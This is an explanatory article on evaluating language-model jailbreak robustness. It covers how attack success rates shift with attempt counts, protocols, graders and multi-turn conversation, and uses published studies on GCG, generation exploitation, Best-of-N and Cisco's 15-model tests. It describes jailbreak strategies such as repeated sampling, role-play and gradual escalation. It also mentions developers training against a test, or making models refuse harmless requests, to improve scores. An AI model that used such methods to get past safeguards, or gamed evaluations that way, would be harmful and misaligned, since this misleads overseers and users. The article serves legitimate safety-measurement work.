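# Why a single robustness score can misrepresent an AI model: how results change with the attacker, the protocol and the grader

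## What a robustness score measures and how it can mislead

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, for instance for help with fraud or weapons. Robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour despite attempts to change it. Developers, universities and government institutes measure it by red teaming, which means attacking the model and counting how often the attack works. They usually publish the result as a single number, which people use to decide which of two models is safer. Whether the number supports that comparison depends on how the testers produced it.

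### The parts of a safety test

A typical test starts with a model and a list of harmful goals that the model should refuse to help with, such as setting up a website that steals passwords. An operator, the person or program that runs the interaction and chooses the next move, then tries to reach each goal. The operator follows an interaction protocol, the full procedure that sets how many attempts each goal gets, how many turns a conversation can last, which tools the model can use, and what safeguards and other software surround it. A grader, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, decides which responses count as failures. The grading is also part of the protocol.

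If the list has 200 goals and the grader decides that the operator reached 30 of them, the attack success rate is 15%. A lower rate is safer. Most published attack success rates come from tests of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is a share of goals, not attacks, so an operator who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth may still get full credit for that goal. How much this matters depends on how many attempts the protocol allows.

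The same paper borrows from medical statistics the distinction between an estimate and an estimand, which is the exact quantity a researcher wants to estimate. Suppose that 65% of patients in a trial survive three years on a new treatment, against 40% on the old one. Those figures are facts about the trial's patients, but the claim that the new treatment is better concerns patients in general. The estimand for the new treatment is the chance of surviving three years across the whole patient population, and the observed 65% is only an estimate of it. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however many patients took part, because the two estimands differ. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-cited jailbreak studies make this kind of comparison.

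An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker reaches a goal. That probability is defined only once a study specifies what counts as a failure, which population of goals its list represents, and what the attacker may do. Many studies leave at least one of these unspecified, so readers get a precise number without a clear idea of what it estimates.

### One model, many scores

It helps to write the score as a function of both the model and the protocol, $R(\text{model}, \text{protocol})$. "The robustness of model A" then looks incomplete, a bit like "the boiling point of water" with no pressure given.

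Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, state the idea formally for tests of ability, where the model answers questions and nobody attacks it. They write the expected correctness of model $m$ on a question $x$ with reference answer $y$ as

$$c_m(x,y;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p_m(\cdot\mid x,\pi)}\,[h(r,y)].$$

Here $\pi$ is the protocol, $r$ is the model's response, and $h$ scores that response between 0 and 1. The expectation depends on $\pi$, so ability is always defined relative to a protocol. A leaderboard that uses one fixed protocol reports the average of $c_m$ over questions under that protocol. Song and colleagues propose averaging over both questions and a distribution of reasonable protocols.

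The step from ability to robustness is short: let $h$ record whether the attacker got what the attacker wanted. A headline score $H$ for model $m$ is then

$$H(m)=\sum_p w_p\,R(m,p),$$

where the weights $w_p$ add up to 1. A test with one fixed protocol gives that protocol a weight of 1 and every other protocol a weight of 0. So a headline number always comes with weights, whether or not anyone sat down to choose them. If a benchmark happens to contain 900 single-message attacks and 100 conversational ones, and its makers report the overall share that succeed, they have given conversations a weight of 0.1.

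### Two models that change places

The following figures are invented, but they show how much can hang on the weights.

| | Single-message attacks that succeed | Conversational attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% |
| Model B | 10% | 15% |

Let $w$ be the share of conversational attacks in the test. Model A's overall rate, in per cent, is $2(1-w)+40w = 2+38w$, and Model B's is $10(1-w)+15w = 10+5w$. If one attack in ten is conversational, A scores 5.8% and B scores 10.5%, so A looks much safer. With an even split, A scores 21% and B 12.5%. The two rates are equal when $2+38w=10+5w$, which gives $w=8/33$, or about 24%. A looks safer below that share, and B looks safer above it.

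Moving from single messages to conversations adds 38 points to A's failure rate and only 5 to B's, which statisticians would call an interaction between model and protocol. This interaction is large enough to produce a rank reversal, in which the two models change order, but not every interaction is. If model C fails 1% of single-message attacks and 12% of conversational ones, its failure rate is lower than B's under both protocols and under any weighted average of them, provided both models get the same weights. If the weights differ, B can appear safer, as it does at 10% against 12% when C is tested only with conversations and B only with single messages. This repeats the two-year and three-year survival mistake, which is easy to make when each developer publishes results from its own test.

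The scores of A and B cross at $w=8/33$, where both are about 11.2%. A reader who sees only the headline score would call the models equally robust and miss that B fails between 10% and 15% of the time whatever the attacker does, while A is close to safe against one kind of attack and badly exposed to the other.

The right choice of $w$ depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to predict how many harmful answers its service will give next month could take $w$ from its own logs of attempted attacks. That choice makes much less sense for a determined attacker, who will find out that A gives way in conversation and attack it that way. The relevant rates are then 40% and 15%. Someone worried about such an attacker should compare the models' results under their worst protocols instead of averaging, though this comparison still covers only the protocols that somebody thought to test.

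*CreditAudit* offers some evidence of how much real models differ in this respect, though only for mild changes of protocol. Song and colleagues gave 13 models three multiple-choice tests: GPQA (hard science questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge). They varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text, telling the model to be cautious, to be brief, or to give only the option letter. They then computed each model's average score and standard deviation across these prompts. The standard deviations ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points. GLM-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had almost the same average, 66.80 and 67.27, but their standard deviations were 1.51 and 2.63.

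Those changes are small and come from harmless rewording, so they don't show how large the effect would be under attack. Averaging can also hide most of a model's sensitivity to the protocol, even in a measure designed to expose it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a standard deviation of 11.07 points on MMLU-Pro alone, but only 2.63 overall. That is possible only if its scores on the other two tests tended to move the opposite way, partly cancelling the swings when the three results were averaged. If the three tests had varied independently, the overall figure would have been about 4.3.

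### Goodhart's law

When a score misleads, people often cite Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing the money supply, and the economist Charles Goodhart examined the results in a 1975 paper. The printed version, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

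Goodhart's later recollections, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describe how central banks that wanted to control inflation needed a more manageable target. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. By Goodhart's own account, this was an offhand remark based on limited observation.

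The best-known wording is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the audit of British universities. Hoskin had used almost the same wording in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996).

A very simple model captures part of the idea. Let $G$ be the goal, the thing people care about, and let $M$ be the measure they can observe. Then

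$$M=G+\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is an error. For robustness, think of $M$ as a safety score on which higher is better, $G$ as how well the model will hold up in use, and $\xi$ as everything that raises the score without making the model any harder to misuse. Now someone selects on $M$, say by buying the model at the top of the table. A very high $M$ usually owes something to a high $G$ and something to a lucky $\xi$, so the winner is on average worse than its score suggests. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent, both follow a bell curve and both vary equally, a model that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average.

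This is a mild sort of harm, since the top scorer is still the best bet. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked when it gets worse, and proved that the answer depends on how common extreme errors are. They keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of candidates by $M$ and look at the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among those that remain:

- When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.
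- When the goal is bounded and the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common, the correlation reaches exactly zero beyond some threshold. Harder selection then gains nothing, a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart.
- When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but far from negligible, the correlation can turn negative. Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with a worse result. This is strong Goodhart.

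How selective we can safely be depends heavily on how a measure's errors are distributed. Suppose a measure has a 0.99 correlation with the goal over the whole population. If its errors follow a bell curve, selection stays useful down to about the best one in 50 billion, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough condition. If the errors are thick-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that selecting fewer than the top 14% can backfire. Selecting the top 1% safely would then require a correlation of about 0.99995. Nobody knows which kind of error robustness scores have, so we can't use this statistical model to determine how much to worry about any particular leaderboard.

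In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) later dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In the bell-curve case, when the goal varies more than the error, they found that the correlation among top candidates still vanishes but the goal keeps rising with the measure, which they call benign. So if the best models on a safety test show little relation between their scores and their behaviour elsewhere, that alone doesn't prove that optimizing for the score has done harm. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also built a case with thick-tailed errors that depend on the goal, in which increasingly strong selection on the measure drives the goal down to its minimum.

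All of these proofs assume that someone picks from a fixed population of candidates, but a developer can also retrain the model until the score improves. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) covers both situations. It defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy collapse, and describes four kinds. The regressional kind is selection on noise, as in the simple model. In the extremal kind, selection pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship never held, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register. In the causal kind, an intervention changes the relationship. The paper's example is a teacher who drills students in general test-taking skill, after which their results on two different tests agree less than before. In the adversarial kind, another party with different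 aims exploits the measure.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects to including the regressional kind in the list, because it doesn't feel like something the original law was about and a definition wide enough to include it is very wide. The objection seems fair. The central banks acted on the economy and the economy responded, whereas choosing the top model from a finished table doesn't change the models in it. Still, on either the broad or the narrow reading, the law applies only when somebody selects or optimises on the measure.

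### Three faults that look alike

That requirement separates Goodhart's law from two other faults which often go by its name.

A robustness score can mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example, a test that defines a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Graders could apply this definition without error, but the result would have no bearing on safety. Real cases are less obvious. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreak benchmark by Chu and colleagues with 160 supposedly harmful requests in 16 categories, drawn from the usage policies of large providers. Models complied with between 31% and 52% of these requests when asked once without a jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. But one of the requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under political activities,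 Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two clearly would not break it. Answering such questions is not a safety failure, so the high attack success rate results from the choice of requests.

Grader errors can also distort a robustness score. In a worked example in the same paper, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. But because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, their expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

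The hidden interaction is a separate fault, and models A and B show it in isolation. Even if every goal on the list is truly harmful and the grader never errs, so that the four rates in the table and their averages are all correct, a single average cannot show that the order of the models depends on the kind of attack. This can happen without anyone gaming the score, and a better list or a better grader would not fix it.

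Goodhart's law, strictly speaking, applies when a measure that was once a useful guide stops being one because people optimize for it. Suppose that models which resisted single-message attacks once tended to resist attacks spread over a conversation too, so a single-message test was a decent guide to both. Buyers then start to choose models by that test, and the developer of model A trains against the test's attacks until their success rate drops from 12% to 2%. The conversational rate stays at 40%. The pressure to improve the score has broken the old relationship between the two rates. Another developer might lower the single-message rate by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

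The table could show the same 2% and 40% for A if its developer had never seen the test and had simply built a model that is weak in long conversations. Attributing the results to Goodhart's law would require other evidence, such as the rates of an earlier version of A, or A's results on new single-message attacks that the developer could not have trained against. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, likewise argues that a symptom alone does not identify any of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart's law, and that a diagnosis needs evidence of the mechanism.

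Sampling error is a separate problem that is often neglected. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Testers can reduce sampling error by adding more goals of the same kind, but even with a million goals per protocol, models A and B would still change places at a conversational share of 24%. The extra goals would only let testers estimate that crossing point more precisely.

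## Counting attempts: one jailbreak comparison recomputed

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, generation exploitation, had an attack success rate of 0.89, while an established method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), had a rate of 0.31. They concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues later reviewed the description of the experiment and found that the two rates measure different things.

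GCG alters the request by automated search. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on each goal, generated one response to the final version and graded it. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They tried 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight responses under each, for a total of 392 responses per goal. They then used a scoring model to pick the most promising response and counted the goal as reached if the grader accepted it.

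### The two estimands

Let $g$ be a goal from the population of goals $\mathcal{D}$, and let $L(g;\phi)$ be the model's response to it under settings $\phi$. Let $J(r,g)$ be 1 if the grader counts response $r$ as a success and 0 if not. The GCG figure estimates

$$\alpha_{\text{GCG}}=\Pr_{g\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J(L(\tau_{500}(g);\phi_0),g)=1\big],$$

where $\tau_{500}(g)$ is the request after 500 search steps and $\phi_0$ is one fixed group of settings. This is a one-shot rate. The figure for generation exploitation estimates

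$$\alpha_{\text{GE}}=\Pr_{g\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,8\}}J(L(g;\phi)_k,g)=1\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of 49 combinations and $k$ numbers the eight responses. The maximum of a list of zeros and ones is 1 as soon as one of them is 1, so this is the probability that at least one of 392 responses succeeds. The expression leaves out the scoring model, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that choosing with the scorer instead of the grader lowered the rate only modestly.

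To see how much 392 attempts can matter, suppose that a single attempt on some goal succeeds with probability $p$ and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in }K)=1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.99^{392}\approx 0.02$, so at least one attempt succeeds about 98% of the time. For the same $p$, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the chance of at least one success as about 60% after 90 attempts. If every goal had the same chance on every response, generation exploitation could have scored 0.89 with a success rate of only 0.56% per response.

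### Why the rates do not convert

Putting GCG's 0.31 into the formula with $K=392$ doesn't repair the comparison, because the formula holds for a single goal and 0.31 is an average over many. For example, two invented models, X and Y, both have a one-shot rate of 10%. On X, a tenth of the goals succeed on every attempt and the rest never do. On Y, every goal has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt.

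| | One attempt | At least one of 10 | At least one of 50 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model Y | 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | about 0% |

If attempts are independent and each goal has its own fixed chance of success, any other model with a one-shot rate of 10% has an at-least-one rate between those of X and Y. By the same reasoning, GCG's 0.31 could have become anything from 31% to practically 100% over 392 attempts, depending on how the chances vary between goals.

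If each attempt on Y has a 5% chance of success on every goal, instead of 10%, Y looks twice as safe as X in a one-shot test. But by the third attempt Y is the worse model, with an attack success rate of 14.3% against X's 10%, and after 50 attempts its rate is 92.3%.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined data on repeated jailbreak attempts against versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly. At high success rates, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded after $K$ attempts fell roughly as $K^{-a}$ for some constant $a$. If $a$ is 0.5, halving that share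 takes four times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this pattern appears when enough requests have a success chance very close to zero, and (under mild assumptions) only then. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request eventually succeeded against it, so there were no highly resistant requests to slow the average's decline.

Those resistant requests also make small tests hard to extrapolate. A tester who sees no success in 100 attempts might record $p=0$, and the formula then predicts no success in 1,000 attempts or in a million. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fitted a curve, a beta distribution, to the spread of chances across requests. If $R_n$ is the at-least-one rate measured after $n$ attempts, they estimate the rate after $N$ attempts as

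$$R_N\approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ comes from the fitted curve. They tried this with three attacks, two models and two graders, predicting the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simple method. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini the true rate was 92.6%. The simple method predicted 77.2% and theirs 89.4%.

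### The rerun

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of generation exploitation's advantage came from the settings and how much from the counting. They sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 combinations of settings, on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. This let them compute a one-shot rate and an at-least-one-in-49 rate for each combination.

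On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness), while the at-least-one rate climbed steadily as the settings became more random. With little randomness, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so most goals have a chance of success close to 0 or 1, as on Model X. More randomness lowers the chance for many goals but lifts others slightly above zero, which makes the model more like Model Y. The average therefore barely changes, but many more goals succeed at least once.

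So changing the settings mostly did not make a single response from this model more dangerous, which partly contradicts what Huang and colleagues had claimed. The settings mattered because the test counted an attack as successful if any of many attempts succeeded. The result was less clear for the 7B model, whose one-shot rate rose noticeably with temperature. The 13B model's one-shot rate was about 0.2, compared with 0.31 for GCG. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but GCG no longer looks like the weaker method when only one attempt is counted.

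If repeated sampling accounts for most of a jailbreak's measured success, the jailbreak may add little to repeating the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' benchmark, which counts a goal as reached if any of roughly 50 attempts succeeds. They sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks Chu and colleagues had tested on that model scored 88%, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others scored below 60%.

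The 83% should be read with caution because the graders in the two studies differed, many of the 160 requests are not clearly harmful, and a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 clearly harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models at home. Llama 2 7B complied with none of them when asked once. When asked 100 times, it gave at least one successful answer to 50% of them according to the grader that reported the lowest rate, and to about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. Some of any such rise may be false alarms, because the grader has $K$ chances to make a mistake on each goal. A grader that wrongly reports success on 1% of harmless responses would count about 39% of goals as reached after 50 attempts, even if every response was harmless.

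Llama 2 is old, and neither 83% nor 50% indicates how a current model would do. But the same arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary between attempts. Even if each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of jailbreaking a much safer model, about 7,000 attempts are more likely than not to include a success.

### Reversals at higher budgets

Later experiments on somewhat newer models show that the number of attempts can decide which attack succeeds more often. When Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt overtook the other within 15 attempts and led by 92.6% to 75.2% after 1,000. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model, up to 100 for each of 200 harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second model to plan its attempts, led Best-of-N,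 which relies on random variation, by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues found a bigger swing on the model Vicuna 7B, where one attack first led another 64% to 32%, then trailed it 16% to 66%. But they changed both the number of parallel searches and the number of responses, so the swing cannot be attributed to the number of attempts alone.

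These reversals are all between attacks, but someone choosing a model needs to know whether models swap places too. The results of He and colleagues imply that two of them did. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B and 93.0% on Llama 3.1 70B, so the larger model looks slightly safer. But the attack used an average of 27.4 calls per goal on the 8B model and 23.0 on the 70B model, counting 100 for each goal it never reached. That average equals the share of goals still unreached, added up over every budget from 0 to 99 calls. The success rate averaged over those budgets was therefore 72.6% on the 8B model and 77.0% on the 70B model, so the larger model must have looked less safe at some of them. The final gap is only six goals out of 200, though, so it may be chance.

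### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two estimands to be quantities whose comparison would support the claim. The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 fails this condition, and would fail it even with a perfect grader and unlimited goals. The second, measurement validity, requires each score to estimate its own estimand accurately.

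To make both conditions checkable, they ask testers to write down a probabilistic threat model,

$$\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C}).$$

Here $s$ is the true criterion for success, the verdict that an ideal expert would give on a response. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of goals that the attacker might have, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of attack conditions, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints. The test replaces $s$ with a grader $J$ and $\mathcal{D}$ with a finite list of requests, so its validity depends on how good these substitutes are. A tester also has to state how the results of individual attempts determine success on a goal, because that sets the form of the estimand.

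A comparison can lack coherence even when the number of attempts is the same. Suppose a model has a higher attack success rate for adult content than for crime. The model might be weaker on adult content, or the benchmark's adult-content requests might just be easier to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if both sets of requests reflect what real users send, because it then describes how often each kind of failure happens in use.

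Using the same procedure on both sides does not guarantee a fair comparison, and a fair comparison sometimes requires different procedures. Giving two versions of a model the same test is invalid if the developer trained the second version on the test questions, while a fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and in French. Similarly, using the same number of attempts, $K$, does not guarantee a fair comparison. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks with equal numbers of responses can differ greatly in how much computation they use, because some also use other models or long searches. He and colleagues still prefer to fix the number of calls to the target, since anyone can count them and providers limit them, whereas outsiders cannot measure the computation inside a closed model.

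Huang and colleagues' result holds as a comparison of whole procedures. Someone who ran generation exploitation would reach more goals than someone who ran GCG, if they ran each exactly as described. This is a much narrower claim than saying the method is more effective, because a GCG user could also sample more than once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more closely matched comparison, which takes 392 of the 500 altered requests that GCG produces during its search and counts a goal as reached if any of them works.

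Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts this critique but objects to the conclusion some people draw from it, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The attempt formula also helps the tester. If a model's true failure rate were 1%, 299 independent trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so seeing none is decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. This evidence covers only the kind of trial the tester ran.

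### Which attacker makes how many attempts

The right $K$ depends on the attacker. A one-shot rate is appropriate for an attacker who asks once and gives up. A company can also use it to estimate what share of harmful requests get a harmful answer, provided its test requests resemble the real ones.

A persistent attacker on a commercial service gets more attempts, but not unlimited ones. He et al. list quotas, rate limits, warnings and account suspension as obstacles. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense? (2026)*, which concerns people who copy a model by querying it, adds other factors, including money, the monitoring of coordinated accounts and the attacker's skill at evading such controls. These limits work best when the provider can link an attacker's sessions, so *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries (2025)* suggests stronger identity or payment checks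 to make disposable accounts harder to obtain. The formula fits this attacker poorly because attempts are not independent if a suspicious request can end the whole series or if the attacker learns from each refusal.

None of those limits applies to a model that people can download, such as Llama 2. An attacker can run it on private hardware as often as they like, so a count of several hundred attempts is reasonable, perhaps even low. But a successful response is only useful to an attacker who can recognise it. Someone with 392 answers to a chemistry question, only one of them correct, may not know which to trust. Huang and colleagues used a scoring model to pick a single response, which was more realistic in this respect than counting any success.

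Other attackers need a jailbreak that works every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose counting an attack as successful only if all $k$ trials succeed, which for independent trials has probability $p^k$. Under this rule Model X is the dangerous one and Y is almost perfectly safe, which reverses their order under the at-least-one rule. In their tests, raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. But the drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the attacks are.

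An attacker may also want one jailbreak that can be reused on many goals. Suppose there are ten goals and ten jailbreaks, and each jailbreak works on only one goal, different for each. Trying all ten reaches every goal, but the best single jailbreak reaches only 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers have called both rates "Top-1". *AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* drops the fixed attempt count and estimates the expected dollar cost of finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a field of harm. For some combinations of model and field, no candidate qualified, so it reports a lower bound of $14,200, with 95% confidence, on the cost of finding one if it exists. *Helpful to a Fault (2026)* similarly measures the time to the first jailbreak within a limited number of strategies and conversational turns.

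Choosing a very large $K$ as a precaution makes the scores bunch together near 100%. The strongest existing attack that He and colleagues tested achieved between 97.0% and 99.5% of goals on all five target models within 100 calls, so the success rates barely distinguish the models. Kaur points out more generally that an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about whether a given model is safe, however high its success rate. The average number of calls still separated the five models a little, from 2.5 on the weakest to 7.1 on the strongest.

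For the most serious harms, a developer has to count attempts over all users together. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the attempt formula with a separate probability for each query. If every query had a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, a million queries would produce them at least once with a probability of about 63%, while a test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing. Ruling out a rate that low with clean results alone would take about three million trials. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the failure probability of each test query and extrapolate from the highest ones. In tests on two Claude models and their untuned base versions, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and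 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

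## Fifteen models tested with one message and with a conversation

Most of the experiments on repeated attempts started each attempt afresh. But a chatbot user can carry on after a refusal, and the model then reads each new message together with everything said so far. A single-turn test consists of one message and one response, while a multi-turn test is a longer exchange. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran both kinds on 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. They did the work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. They concluded that a model's single-turn rate is a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks in a conversation.

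### The two conditions

The fifteen models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn condition, each model received the same 2,006 messages, which makes 30,090 across all fifteen. Each message was a complete attack, and the model answered it once. The single-turn attack success rate is the share of messages that worked.

In the multi-turn condition, the attacker could adjust each message to the model's previous responses. Conley and Chang counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks, not of conversations, that reached their objective. Each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, and Conley and Chang don't explain how the attacks within a conversation are related. For both conditions, they used the verdicts in Cisco's records and did not regrade any responses.

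### Models that changed places

Single-turn rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. These are the results for eight of the 15 models, counting Grok's two settings separately, as Cisco did:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
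| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Amazon's three Nova models were the only ones that did better in a conversation than with a single message, as the trade publication SC Media noted. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn attack success rate of the 15 models and the lowest multi-turn rate.

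Nova 2 Lite and Gemini 3 Pro behave much like the invented models A and B. Their combined rates, $18.10+55.25w$ for Gemini and $34.05-26.16w$ for Nova, are equal when $w$, the share of attacks that are conversational, is about 19.6%. The share in Cisco's data is 18.8%, so pooling all the attacks gives nearly equal rates, about 28.5% for Gemini and 29.1% for Nova, even though their multi-turn rates are 65 points apart.

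A single-turn test can also miss a difference between models. On single messages, the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differ by about half a point, too little to distinguish them reliably given margins of error of 0.6 and 0.7 points. In conversation, GPT-5.4's rate is more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Five attack strategies

Cisco sorted the multi-turn attacks into five main strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation. The average success rate across all models ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy, however, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points.

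Conley and Chang argue from these spreads that an overall multi-turn rate can hide important differences between strategies. The spreads are weak evidence for this because the models' overall multi-turn rates differ by as much as 80.41 points. We would therefore expect gaps of about 80 points between models within each strategy even if each model responded the same way to all five. A strategy that worked unusually well on some models and unusually badly on others would be better evidence.

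Cisco's earlier study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), shows a similar pattern. It tested the same five strategies on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reframing a refused request was the least successful strategy against Mistral Large 2 (89.15%), Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, but the most successful against Phi-4 (60.71%), GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 1B.

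In that study, all eight models did worse in conversation, and the average attack success rate rose from 13.11% to 64.21%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two- to tenfold, but the rates in their table show increases of 1.7 to 8.5 times. They compared 1,024 randomly chosen messages per model with 499 conversations built on 96 harmful goals. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both wrote the conversational attacks and graded the responses, and they warn that its grades may include both false positives and false negatives.

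They suspect that the gaps reflect how much each developer cares about safety, and they attribute Gemma's small rise of 10.53 points to Google's attention to safety. Cisco's own summary of the 2026 study repeats the idea for closed models. But Gemini 3 Pro, which had the largest rise in that study, is also a Google model. Gemma 3 1B is very small and may be less able to follow a long attack through to a harmful result.

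### Switching reasoning on

Grok 4.1 Fast can answer at once or reason first. With reasoning switched on, its multi-turn rate fell by 44.83 points, from 88.30% to 43.47%, while its single-turn rate fell by only 10.17 points.

This is the study's cleanest comparison because each fall comes from running the same test on the same model with one setting changed. The setting matters more in conversation even if we measure the change by odds instead of points. The odds of a successful attack fell about tenfold in conversation and by a factor of about 1.6 on single messages. A company that reads the results for one setting but deploys the other, perhaps because the other is faster, would be relying on the wrong number.

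But more reasoning doesn't always make a model safer. *Helpful to a Fault* tested GPT-5.1 in multi-turn attacks in English, Ukrainian and Telugu, with no reasoning, medium effort and high effort. The model was less likely to carry out harmful tasks with reasoning than without it, but medium effort was consistently safer than high. The Grok result is a good reason to report the reasoning setting, but it doesn't support a general rule about which setting is safest.

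### Did the number of turns cause the gap?

Cisco ran the same two tests on every model, so its results show that the tests rank models differently. Attributing that difference to the number of turns is much harder, because the tests also differed in other ways.

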